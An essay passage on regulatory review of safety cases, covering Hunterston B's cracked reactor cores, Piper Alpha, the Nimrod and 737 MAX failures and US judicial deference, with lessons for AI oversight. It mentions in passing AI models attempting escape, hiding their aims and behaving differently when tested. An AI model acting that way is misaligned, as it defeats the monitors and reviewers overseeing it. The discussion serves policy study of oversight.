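The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses Britain's nuclear sites. The licence holder is responsible for both the safety case and the risk, and remains so even if ONR agreed to a case that turns out to be wrong. It must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing them further would cost grossly more than the extra safety is worth.

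Each licence carries 36 standard conditions, and several create hold points, stages that the operator may not pass without ONR's permission. Under Condition 30, ONR can require its consent before a reactor restarts after a periodic shutdown. Condition 22 requires the company to have its own procedure for controlling plant changes that affect safety. Under its procedure, EDF, which ran Hunterston B, asked for ONR's agreement to a new safety case for the reactor cores. The hold point was therefore partly in the company's own rules, but the licence made those rules binding. California's SB 53 also holds developers to their own frameworks, but it doesn't require those frameworks to include a promise to wait for an official's consent.

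ONR's inspectors pick the claims in a safety case on which safety most depends and trace them to the evidence, rather than checking every calculation. This is known as sampling in depth. The inspectors judge what they find against ONR's published Safety Assessment Principles and more detailed technical guides, one of which covers graphite reactor cores. They also look for dangers that the company left out. The inspector who examined the graphite at Hunterston wrote that the assessment followed the structure of EDF's case but was not "led by or limited to" its arguments.

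### The cracks at Hunterston B

Hunterston B had two gas-cooled reactors, numbered 3 and 4. Each core contained about 3,000 graphite bricks, locked together by keys and slots, with channels for the fuel and the control rods. Radiation slowly shrinks the bricks until they crack, as engineers had long expected. Enough cracked bricks could distort the channels, and in an earthquake the control rods might then fail to drop in and shut the reactor down.

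EDF intended to run each reactor with no more than 350 cracked bricks. It had shown that a core could still function with 700, and the difference was its safety margin.

EDF shut Reactor 3 for an inspection in March 2018. Beforehand, it had told ONR which results would let the reactor restart as planned, which might shorten the next operating period, and which would require a new safety case. ONR's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019) gives the threshold for a new case as more than 13 newly cracked bricks in the sampled channels. The inspection found 25. In 11 of them, a crack in one brick had broken its neighbour, which EDF's forecasts had not allowed for.

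EDF had inspected only some of the channels, so it used a statistical model to estimate the number of cracked bricks in the whole core. The best estimate was 377, with 99.9 percent confidence that there were no more than 505. After consulting ONR, EDF decided to keep the reactor shut until it had a new safety case. EDF could stop the reactor on its own, but it needed ONR's consent to restart it. It had also defined a bad result before the inspection, whereas OpenAI's published conditions for its August 2026 restart had no reported pass mark.

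During the pause, EDF inspected 38 more channels and found 70 cracked bricks. Some seemed likely to break into three or more pieces. Small bits of graphite had also come loose and could block the flow of gas that cools the fuel. The existing safety case did not justify running with either problem.

### Four months for Reactor 4

Reactor 4, which EDF shut in October 2018, had aged about nine months less. At the same confidence level, the model estimated that it had at most 319 cracked bricks, which was within the limit, but the reactor would soon have exceeded that limit.

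EDF asked to run Reactor 4 for four months. It proposed raising the operating limit from 350 cracked bricks to 700 and the demonstrated tolerance from 700 to 1,331. It argued that improved modelling showed the control rods would still enter the core at these higher levels of damage. It also argued that keeping the reactor shut was not reasonably practicable because of lost electricity sales, and that waiting for more proof would cost far too much for the small reduction in risk. AI developers make much the same argument when they say that delay would put them behind their competitors.

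As well as EDF's modelling, ONR considered separate forecasts of how wide the cracks would open, made by statisticians at the Health and Safety Laboratory, a government laboratory. These forecasts were marginally worse than EDF's, but the predicted state of the core was similar. ONR also drew on materials experts at the universities of Manchester and Birmingham and on its own committee of independent graphite specialists.

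The graphite inspector was less willing to accept EDF's argument about debris. In EDF's laboratory tests, debris blocked up to 12.5 percent of the opening through which gas reaches the fuel, and the fuel's metal casing stayed well below its temperature limit. But EDF extrapolated from the tests that the casing would reach that limit at a blockage of 16.4 percent and melt at 17.6 percent. EDF replied that a blockage this large was very unlikely. The inspector thought nobody could estimate the likelihood with confidence, and told the colleague assessing accidents to assume a frequency of one such blockage in 10,000 years per reactor and make sure the plant could withstand it.

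The inspector also found that EDF had not supplied enough evidence for the new limits, and would not accept them until EDF did more analysis, including of cracks up to 18 mm wide. ONR rates each case as the company first submitted it, so it rated this one amber because of the gaps.

The restriction was set at four months because Reactor 4's core would still be younger at the end of that time than Reactor 3's already was, so engineers could check the forecast for Reactor 4 against Reactor 3. The model predicted at most 467 cracked bricks in Reactor 4, compared with 505 in Reactor 3. The comparison was imperfect because Reactor 4 contained some bricks that shrank unusually fast, and the model predicted that it would have more bricks with two or more cracks (59, compared with 46). The inspector still gave the comparison a lot of weight, since some of EDF's earlier forecasts had proved "not wholly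 accurate" when there was no older core to check them against.

ONR gave permission in August 2019, ten months after the shutdown. Its *Hunterston B Reactor 4* (2019) states that the reactor's longer-term condition "remains uncertain" and that EDF would have to justify any further operation.

### Reactor 3 and the earthquake model

Reactor 3 was a harder case because no other reactor of its type had more cracking. EDF submitted its safety case in June 2019, asking for six months of operation. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) sets out EDF's argument. EDF made a cautious prediction of how damaged the core would be at the end of that period, then showed that the core would still work with more damage. The difference between these two levels of damage was the safety margin.

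| Bricks | Predicted after six months | Level EDF showed to be tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| All cracked bricks | 781 | 1,331 |
| One crack, open 6–12 mm | 109 | 831 |
| One crack, open more than 12 mm | 22 | 200 |
| Two or more cracks | 49 | 300 |

The total in the first row matters least, although it had kept the reactor shut. A brick with a single crack less than 6 mm wide behaves almost like an intact one, so most of the 781 would barely distort the core. The margins in the other rows are much larger. A regulator that looked only at the total would have misjudged the danger. A regulator could make the same mistake by counting an AI model's escape attempts without considering how serious each one was.

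EDF then found that its earthquake modelling had been too optimistic. The earlier model had not properly captured how the building would rock, and some of the keys that hold the bricks together could be up to 45 percent weaker than EDF had assumed. ONR had already examined the earlier analysis and let Reactor 4 restart based on it. Its inspectors, with outside help, had sampled the right part of the case but missed the error. The error did no harm because no earthquake came, and the four-month limit kept the period of risk short.

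The corrected model predicted that many more keys would fail in an earthquake. The graphite inspector was concerned that a failing key might crack the brick it was attached to, leaving the core in a worse state than EDF had predicted. According to ONR's *An operational safety case for Hunterston B R3 to a core burn-up 
* (2020), the assessment could not proceed until EDF had dealt with this concern. EDF calculated that a one-in-10,000-year earthquake might leave up to 100 more bricks with two or more cracks. With the 49 already predicted, that made about 150, half of what the core could tolerate.

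ONR also had EDF redo its forecast for Reactor 3 after an inspection of Reactor 4 in January 2020 produced new data, and ONR's independent advisers got similar results. The inspector thought an unlucky arrangement of cracked bricks could double the distortion of the channels. EDF ran its model with 50 arrangements instead of ten and found no more such outliers. The inspector still treated a doubling as plausible and accepted the case only because the margin was large enough to allow for it.

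When ONR agreed to the restart, EDF had not yet fully analysed how an earthquake might open gaps in the sleeves around the fuel. ONR judged that this was not serious enough to prevent the restart and kept it on a list of issues to follow up. It also confirmed that EDF had followed its own internal review process, the only kind of review that would have taken place at OpenAI.

ONR gave permission on 27 August 2020, 29 months after the shutdown and 14 months after EDF submitted the case. ONR (2020) reported that its own work took more than two years. ONR (2020) and ONR (2021) describe further permissions. All of them set the limit in terawatt-days, which measure the total energy the core has produced, because the graphite ages with use.

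| Permission | Reactor | Limit (terawatt-days) | Approximate running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 4 | 16.025 | Four months |
| August 2020 | 3 | 16.425 | Six months |
| September 2020 | 4 | 16.25 | Six months |
| April 2021 | 3 | 16.7 | Six months |
| April 2021 | 4 | 16.52 | Six months |

The April 2021 permissions were the last, and the station then moved on to removing its fuel. The graphite inspector had already warned in 2020 that EDF's method was "approaching its limit of viability". In September 2025 an ONR inspector was still assessing the safety case for the period after defuelling, and ONR (2025) recommended agreeing to it.

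### How far ONR tested EDF's decision

A sceptic could say that ONR only ratified EDF's requests, and the approvals alone can't disprove this. EDF exceeded a limit, asked for a higher one and got it, and for both of the first restarts ONR allowed the running time that EDF had requested.

The published assessments make that hard to believe, though. ONR twice found that the original submission did not have enough evidence and would not finish its assessment until EDF had supplied more, so the cases it approved were better than the ones it received. ONR's advisers did their own calculations on the forecasts of cracking, which came close to the deepest kind of review. Elsewhere, ONR mostly judged EDF's reasoning. The public can read which arguments the inspectors doubted and why they eventually accepted them, which nobody can do for the US government's review of GPT-5.6.

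The reactor also stayed shut by default until ONR consented. Two and a half weeks before the first restart, EDF's *Community update* (2019) told local residents that the company could not be certain how long ONR would take. Such a rule lets a regulator take another month if it needs one. If EDF had been free to restart after 30 days, the inspector would have had to pursue the questions about debris under a deadline.

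But the review depended on EDF's competence and candour. EDF found the faults in the earthquake model and included them in its safety cases. EDF's *Safety regulator gives permission for the restart of Hunterston B reactor* (2019) describes two earlier layers of scrutiny, an internal assurance team and a committee of independent industry experts. A regulator that examines only a sample of a safety case relies on such people to find many of the faults in the rest.

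### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 a gas leak on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, led to explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing that the valve was missing. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. In his 1990 report he called the government's inspections of the platform superficial and recommended that offshore operators prepare safety cases. He also wanted to move responsibility for safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

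Under British regulations made in 1992, an offshore installation may not operate unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has accepted its safety case. Platforms that were already running had until November 1995 to comply. The operator must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show that it controls them, and provide a refuge where people can survive a fire long enough to escape. Later rules added independent checks of the equipment on which safety depends.

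Safety seems to have improved. No accident on a British platform since 1988 has approached Piper Alpha's death toll, and serious leaks of oil and gas are much less common than in the 1990s.

The long period without a disaster is weaker evidence than it looks. British offshore production had been going for about 20 years when Piper Alpha exploded. If disasters on that scale happened at random once every 20 years on average, and safety never improved, the chance of a 35-year gap would still be e^(−35/20), or about 17 percent. The figures for leaks are more informative because leaks are frequent, but other things changed over the same period. Production declined after 1999, technology improved, and other safety rules came in during the 1990s. Operators had also begun moving shutdown valves and improving escape routes before Cullen reported. The safety case regime probably contributed to the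 improvement, but nobody can say how much.

An accepted safety case also didn't guarantee good maintenance. Between 2004 and 2007, more than a decade after the regime began, HSE inspected nearly 100 installations and found widespread weaknesses in how operators maintained safety-critical equipment. Accepted cases have failed far more badly in aviation. The offshore inspections suggest that a reviewer of an AI safety case needs to go back during a run and check that the monitor and sandbox still work as the developer described.

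### What demanding review costs

Delay was probably the largest cost at Hunterston. Assuming Reactor 3 would otherwise have produced 480 megawatts and electricity sold for £50 per megawatt-hour, 29 months of lost output was worth about £500 million. The true cost was lower, because the reactor needed some maintenance anyway and the pause postponed some of the wear on its core. The evidence was expensive too. Utility Week reports £125 million of investment in research with British universities.

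ONR and HSE charge companies for much of their regulatory work. Fees let a regulator hire specialists without depending on a yearly grant like CAISI's $10 million. Fees also make the regulator financially dependent on the industry, but less so than an evaluator whom a developer hires, because a nuclear operator can't stop paying ONR when it dislikes a finding.

In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a government-commissioned review led by the economist John Fingleton, argued that British nuclear regulation had become too cautious. It said that overlapping regulators and a culture of avoiding risk had raised costs, sometimes for very little extra safety. It proposed a single commission to lead on nuclear decisions, and clearer guidance on when a risk is low enough that a company can stop spending to reduce it.

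Environmental groups disputed the taskforce's account of what wildlife protection costs. On safety, defenders of strict regulation can point out that late design changes, inexperienced suppliers and poor project management also make reactors expensive. Neither reply answers the central complaint, because a regulator gets blamed for an accident it allowed but seldom for a safe reactor it delayed. Hunterston offers some evidence for each side. The inspector's demands about earthquakes dealt with a real error, but the two reactors ran safely through periods of operation that EDF had wanted to start sooner. Their safe operation doesn't show that the demands were excessive, since the severe earthquake in question was unlikely in any given year.

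### What does not carry over to AI

ONR's inspectors could rely on physics that engineers have studied for decades. They knew what the graphite had to do and could calculate how far a channel could bend before a control rod stuck. Even so, they were surprised in 2018 when an inspection found that cracks were breaking neighbouring bricks. AI developers have no comparable theory of when a model will try to escape or deceive. Unlike a brick, a model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour.

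The core changed slowly as well. Inspections showed cracks widening by about 3 mm per terawatt-day, so a typical crack in Reactor 3 would have widened by less than a millimetre during its six months of operation. The evidence was still useful after a 14-month review. At Anthropic's recent pace, a developer would finish about ten models in that time. A regulator reviewing AI could grant similarly short permissions, with limits set in training steps or computing power instead of terawatt-days, but it would have to make each decision in days or weeks.

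Reactor 4 also had an older twin. A smaller or earlier AI model can give some warning of what the next one will do, but the next model always differs from it in more than age, and new abilities may appear as models grow.

The biggest difference may be that ONR and EDF agreed on what failure meant, so they did not have to settle that question while the reactor stood idle. The control rods had to go in even during an earthquake of a severity expected once in 10,000 years. An AI regulator with the same powers would first have to decide how likely and how harmful an escape would need to be to keep a training run paused.

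## Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX: reviews that missed the flaw

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence and an independent adviser had both signed off the safety case for the aircraft, XV230. In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the design in 2017.

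The 737 MAX could not carry passengers until the FAA approved it, so it had passed a hold point much like the one at Hunterston B. The Nimrods were already in service and kept flying while engineers wrote the aircraft's safety case. For both aircraft, people at the manufacturer had recorded signs of the danger before the review ended.

### Four years on the Nimrod safety case

The danger in the Nimrod built up over two decades. Around 1969, its manufacturer ran a hot-air duct through a bay next to a fuel tank. Engineers extended the ducting around 1979. An in-flight refuelling system, which became permanent around 1989, gave fuel another way into the bay. The pipes could reach about 400°C, and the bay had nothing to put out a fire.

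Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on the duct. BAE Systems, the successor to the manufacturers, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*. Most of the wreckage was lost, so some doubt was reasonable. But a competent safety case would have dealt with fuel reaching that duct from any source.

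BAE wrote the first two phases of the safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to Haddon-Cave's report, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

When BAE handed over its part of the Nimrod safety case in 2004, it had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open", meaning nobody had yet shown they were under control. It had also left 30 percent "Unclassified", without a risk rating. Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that BAE's managers gave the impression the job was finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

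The ministry's team and QinetiQ could have found this out by reading BAE's reports, which vaguely recommended "further work" on many of the open hazards. The ministry had put a fairly junior person in charge, and its team did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical handover meeting and later signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

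Even a quick check by a reviewer who knew nothing about ducts would probably have exposed the problem. If the reviewer had picked five hazards at random, the chance of finding at least one open would have been about 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 percent.

The ministry's team then rated the outstanding risks itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004, four months before the team finished, a hot-air duct had burst in another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the burst should have been a "wake up call".

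He traced much of the carelessness to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. By the rule of thumb used for Larch's sandbox, 30 years without losing an aircraft in this way gives a 95 percent upper bound on the loss rate of 3/30 a year, or one loss every ten years across the fleet. The rule also assumes a constant risk, but the ministry had added in-flight refuelling, flown the aircraft harder from the late 1990s and kept extending their service life.

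Because the reviewers believed the aircraft was safe, they also saw open hazards as merely unfinished paperwork. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, knew how the aircraft behaved in service and were the most likely to disagree. None of them helped write the safety case, and few knew it existed.

The ministry was under financial pressure too. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's report, describes how the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut output costs by 20 percent over about five years. This pressure may explain why a junior person ran the project, but it hardly excuses an independent adviser for signing without reading.

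### Do safety cases encourage false confidence?

Haddon-Cave's speech lists a dozen common faults in military safety cases. Some concern length and language, but two are more fundamental. Auditors paid little attention to the argument and checked instead whether the team had followed the process, and the people writing the safety cases argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. Haddon-Cave noted that Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector testified there that auditors seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate.

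In a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued more generally that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. Engineers already try to build safe systems and usually believe they have succeeded, so a safety specialist adds more by looking for ways the system could do harm than by trying to show that it is safe.

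The Nimrod case supports her argument only in part. BAE's engineers looked for hazards and listed the one that probably destroyed XV230. The bias seems to have mattered later, when everyone was ready to treat a list with large gaps as proof of safety. Searching for hazards would not have been enough unless someone had also refused to sign off while serious ones were unresolved.

Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, has raised a related objection to safety cases for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues report his view that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they distort what people believe, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Anthropic's follow-ups with the five people who first gave worrying answers in its staff survey show how such a distortion could arise. Each follow-up may have been fair, but people who misread a question can err in either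 direction, so a company that rechecks only the worrying answers will end up with a result that is too reassuring.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is attacking a poor version of the method, one they also reject. They want developers to collect evidence about risk from the start of development and base the safety argument on it. Developers would keep a hazard log, a running list of dangers and what remains to be done about each. A named "risk owner" would decide whether to accept any remaining risk or do more to reduce it. In Larch's log, the drop in written reasoning would have its own entry, and someone would have to test the monitor again or sign the decision not to.

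This would be an improvement, but the Nimrod had a hazard list too, and the ministry's team formally accepted the risk from H73. Feakins and colleagues can say that the team did this badly, but if every failure is blamed on bad practice, no failure can count against the method. A regulator also has to plan for the safety cases that companies will actually write.

Experience since Nimrod suggests that good practice is hard to establish. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them, but make them shorter and have them written in-house with help from front-line crews. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Britain's military air regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, kept both the method and the name. Yet its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* says that audits still found safety cases "poorly understood",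 and that too often they were stores of evidence with no argument connecting it to a claim.

Others have more faith in hostile review. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whom Haddon-Cave cites, wrote that building a safety case and challenging one take different skills, and that the skills needed to challenge one are too often missing. Clymer and colleagues suggested that AI regulators read the developer's safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither objection shows that reading both would work badly.

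The best evidence that hostile review works in AI is the outside review of DeepMind's scheming safety case, which found an unsupported premise using only public documents. An adviser who had read the Nimrod reports with the same hostility would almost certainly have questioned hazard H73. But a hostile reader can object to any document, so the regulator also needs a rule for deciding which objections are serious enough to justify withholding approval.

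### How Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft

Civil aviation has no single safety case for an airliner. The Military Aviation Authority explains that the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a safety argument about their own part. It says this works because commercial flying takes place in a stable and well-understood setting. The 737 MAX showed how a new automatic system can disturb that arrangement. Boeing's argument depended on how airline pilots would react to a fault in a system that most of them did not know existed.

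The system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. An aircraft stalls if its "angle of attack", the angle at which its wings meet the air, gets too high. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that in both crashes a faulty sensor had falsely indicated a stall and MCAS had responded by forcing the nose down.

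The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's own staff to check the design. Under its Organization Designation Authorization scheme, the agency lets a manufacturer set up a unit of employees who approve work on the FAA's behalf. They owe a duty to the FAA, but the company pays and promotes them. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of Boeing's 87 certification plans for the MAX, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft.

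There are good reasons for such a scheme. The FAA could never employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, and the people who know a design best usually work for its manufacturer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, pointed out that American airlines had lost only one passenger in more than ten years under this system. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), does not settle whether delegation is desirable in general.

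But the panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did this work, according to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* said the company was "effectively auditing its own design".

#### MCAS after the early assessment

Boeing first designed the MCAS software for a rare manoeuvre, a tightening turn at high speed. That version needed readings of both the angle of attack and the force of the turn before it acted. It could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by only about 0.6 degrees.

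During flight testing, Boeing found that the MAX also needed help at low speed, and extended MCAS to provide it. There is no strong turning force to measure at low speed, so the software could now act on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Air also pushes less hard on the tail, so MCAS needed to move the tail surface further to have the same effect, and Boeing raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. FAA (2022) lists safety issues the agency later identified, including the reliance on a single sensor, how far MCAS could move the tail surface, and its ability to reset and push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it.

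The change made the early assessment out of date. A mistaken push of 0.6 degrees would have been a nuisance, but repeated pushes of up to 2.5 degrees near the ground could overpower a confused crew. The Joint Authorities Technical Review described a change from a "relatively benign" system to a much more aggressive one. In its letter to the FAA, it asked whether poor communication was partly to blame for the failure to see the consequences, without quite asserting that it was.

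#### What the FAA did not know

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but few of its staff understood how it had changed. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports the panel's finding that Boeing's certification documents did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". Different people saw different parts of the system. The FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to properly judge the tests that Boeing proposed.

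Some of the missing information directly concerned whether pilots could cope with a false activation. Boeing's analysis assumed that a crew would start to correct one within about four seconds. The House transportation committee's final report, published by its Democratic majority staff in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the outcome catastrophic. Several employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

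The FAA also agreed in 2016 to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, but the officials who agreed to this did not know about the low-speed version. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022, so how much individuals deliberately concealed is still disputed.

Insurance Journal's *Global Safety Regulators Fault U.S., 'Undue Pressure' from Boeing for 737 Max* (2019) reports that the FAA itself sometimes broke its own rules, used outdated procedures and lacked the resources and expertise to vet the changes fully. Its rules on modified aircraft also made the problem harder to see. The MAX was a new version of a design the FAA first certified in 1967, so officials had to reassess only the parts that had changed and the areas those changes affected. The Joint Authorities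 Technical Review found that the FAA had followed this rule, but that it did not adequately cover how changes add up, how systems interact or how pilots respond. The review concluded that an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe.

The FAA knew much more after the first crash. On 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for the fault. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the worldwide fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, because officials judged that the new procedure would protect passengers. The second crash came on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later. Missing information can't fully explain the delay in grounding the aircraft, since officials had the December estimate.

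### Delegation cut back and partly restored

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses what manufacturers must disclose as well as who makes the decisions. Manufacturers of large airliners must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail and any later changes to it. Such a rule would have required Boeing to disclose the low-speed version of MCAS.

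The act kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it at the largest manufacturers, and it assigns advisers to them. Managers who interfere with these employees' work face penalties. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond, such as the four seconds Boeing allowed for pilots to react.

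Boeing was slow to change after the new law passed. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress set up under the act reported that Boeing's senior managers and other staff saw the company's safety culture very differently. The panel also found that some Boeing employees who act for the FAA still had reason to fear retaliation if they raised concerns.

The FAA had meanwhile taken back some work from Boeing. In November 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. After a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped Boeing's production.

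In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. From late September 2025 it again let Boeing issue some certificates for both aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. This lets the agency compare the two sets of inspections, and officials will have a reason to investigate if Boeing's inspectors find far fewer faults than the FAA's. The FAA said the arrangement would also free its inspectors to watch the production line, where they might catch faults earlier.

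But issuing these certificates is a different task from approving a design. An FAA inspector could have examined every 737 MAX in 2018 and found that each one matched the approved drawings, MCAS included. The FAA may have improved manufacturing by taking back the job of issuing certificates, but protection against another flaw like MCAS depends mainly on the disclosure rules and on whether FAA engineers understand what the manufacturer discloses.

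### Unread reports and missing information

The Nimrod's reviewers had the important document but did not test it. The FAA tested some of what it had, but lacked information that would have changed the result. As the table shows, a check that works against one of these failures may do little about the other. The judgements in the table are estimates made with hindsight.

| Check | Nimrod's hot-air duct | MCAS |
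|---|---|---|
| Count the hazards still open | Would have exposed the gaps | Little help, because the paperwork looked complete |
| Read the file and try to prove the aircraft unsafe | Very likely to find H73 | Might fail, because parts of the file described the older version |
| Ask engineers what has changed since the assessment | Some help, with the refuelling system and the aircraft's age | Likely to reveal the low-speed version |
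| Ask the people who operate it | Likely to reveal fuel leaks | Little help before the first crash, because pilots did not know about MCAS |
| Test it with a failed sensor | Not applicable | Likely to reveal the danger to a crew |

The first two checks need only a reviewer who reads the file and does not already believe the system is safe. A government that receives AI safety cases could do both with a small staff, even without access to the models. The checks that would have caught MCAS need access to engineers and to the current system, and a reviewer who knows what to ask.

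Ending delegation might not have exposed the MAX's flaw, because FAA engineers would still have depended on Boeing to tell them that MCAS had changed. Delegation made this worse because the employees who stood between Boeing and the FAA had a reason to keep quiet. AI companies rely even more on their own staff. Boeing's authorised employees had a legal duty to the FAA, while the internal teams that developers promised to form under the White House accord answer to their companies.

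Because AI models change so often, a regulator would depend even more on developers to report changes. Larch's safety case lapses if it adds a tool, but Larch decides whether a software update counts as adding a tool. Boeing had a similar choice about how to describe the new MCAS. A regulator could rely less on such choices by requiring a list of every change since the developer collected its evidence. It could also question the engineers who made the changes, without their managers in the room.

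## Courts reviewing agencies: what deference does in practice

American courts' review of federal agencies is the best-documented form of deferential review. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, people who object to an agency's decision can ask a court to set it aside. On most questions of fact and policy, the court defers to any reasonable decision. The alternative is *de novo* review, in which the court decides the question afresh. Courts publish their opinions, so scholars have counted how often agencies win under each standard.

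### State Farm and the missing airbags

A court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". The leading case on this standard concerned car safety. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts, which protect people who forget to buckle up. Its safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and expected 60 percent of new cars to have airbags. But by 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and drivers could permanently unhook most of these belts. NHTSA concluded that the rule might achieve little for its cost of about $1 billion, and cancelled it. Insurers, including State Farm, sued.

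White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, gave the Supreme Court's test. A decision is normally arbitrary if the agency did any of the following:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem
- gave an explanation that runs counter to its own evidence
- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise

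NHTSA failed on the second point. It still believed airbags worked, so if belts were defeating the rule, the obvious remedy was to require airbags. "Not one sentence" of its statement discussed that option. The carmakers' lawyers offered reasons for rejecting it, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but Justice White refused to consider reasons the agency had not given. All nine justices agreed on this part.

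The justices split five to four on the belts. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary ones. NHTSA replied that the surveyed cars would not start unless the belt was fastened, and that their buyers were unusual. White left it to the agency to judge how much weight the surveys deserved. But he thought it had overlooked inertia, since a driver who reattaches an automatic belt once will wear it on every later trip until he unhooks it again. The four dissenters applied the same standard to the same record and found NHTSA's explanation adequate.

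The Court sent the decision back to NHTSA to reconsider, without ordering airbags. According to a later Justice Department brief, the Department of Transportation then required automatic protection in all new cars, phased in from September 1986. Deferential review had changed the outcome, but the new requirement started four years after the cancelled one would have, a delay much longer than a reinforcement learning run.

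### Baltimore Gas and predictions nobody can check

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste in permanent underground storage would release nothing harmful once the site was sealed. The Court upheld this assumption in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, eighteen days before State Farm. Writing for all eight justices who took part, O'Connor (1983) said that a court reviewing predictions "at the frontiers of science" must generally be "at its most deferential".

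The deference depended on how the commission had handled uncertainty. Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* explains that the commission had disclosed the scientific uncertainty and estimated the environmental risks conservatively. A developer that hid its doubts, or made optimistic estimates at every step, could not rely on the case.

Even so, the rule means that courts review agencies least closely on the questions about which the least is known. Its defenders would answer that judges know even less about such questions than the agency does. But how much uncertainty to accept is also a moral choice, as *Environmental Decisionmaking* argues about standards of proof in environmental cases. Expertise in geology does not settle that choice. The United States still has no permanent storage site for waste from commercial reactors, so nobody has been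 able to test the commission's assumption. A developer's claim that its next model will not hide its aims is a similar prediction, though events might test it within weeks.

### Questions of law and environmental reports

From 1984 until 2024, courts also deferred to agencies on some questions of law. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, if a statute was ambiguous, a court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency that administered it. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still consider the agency's view.

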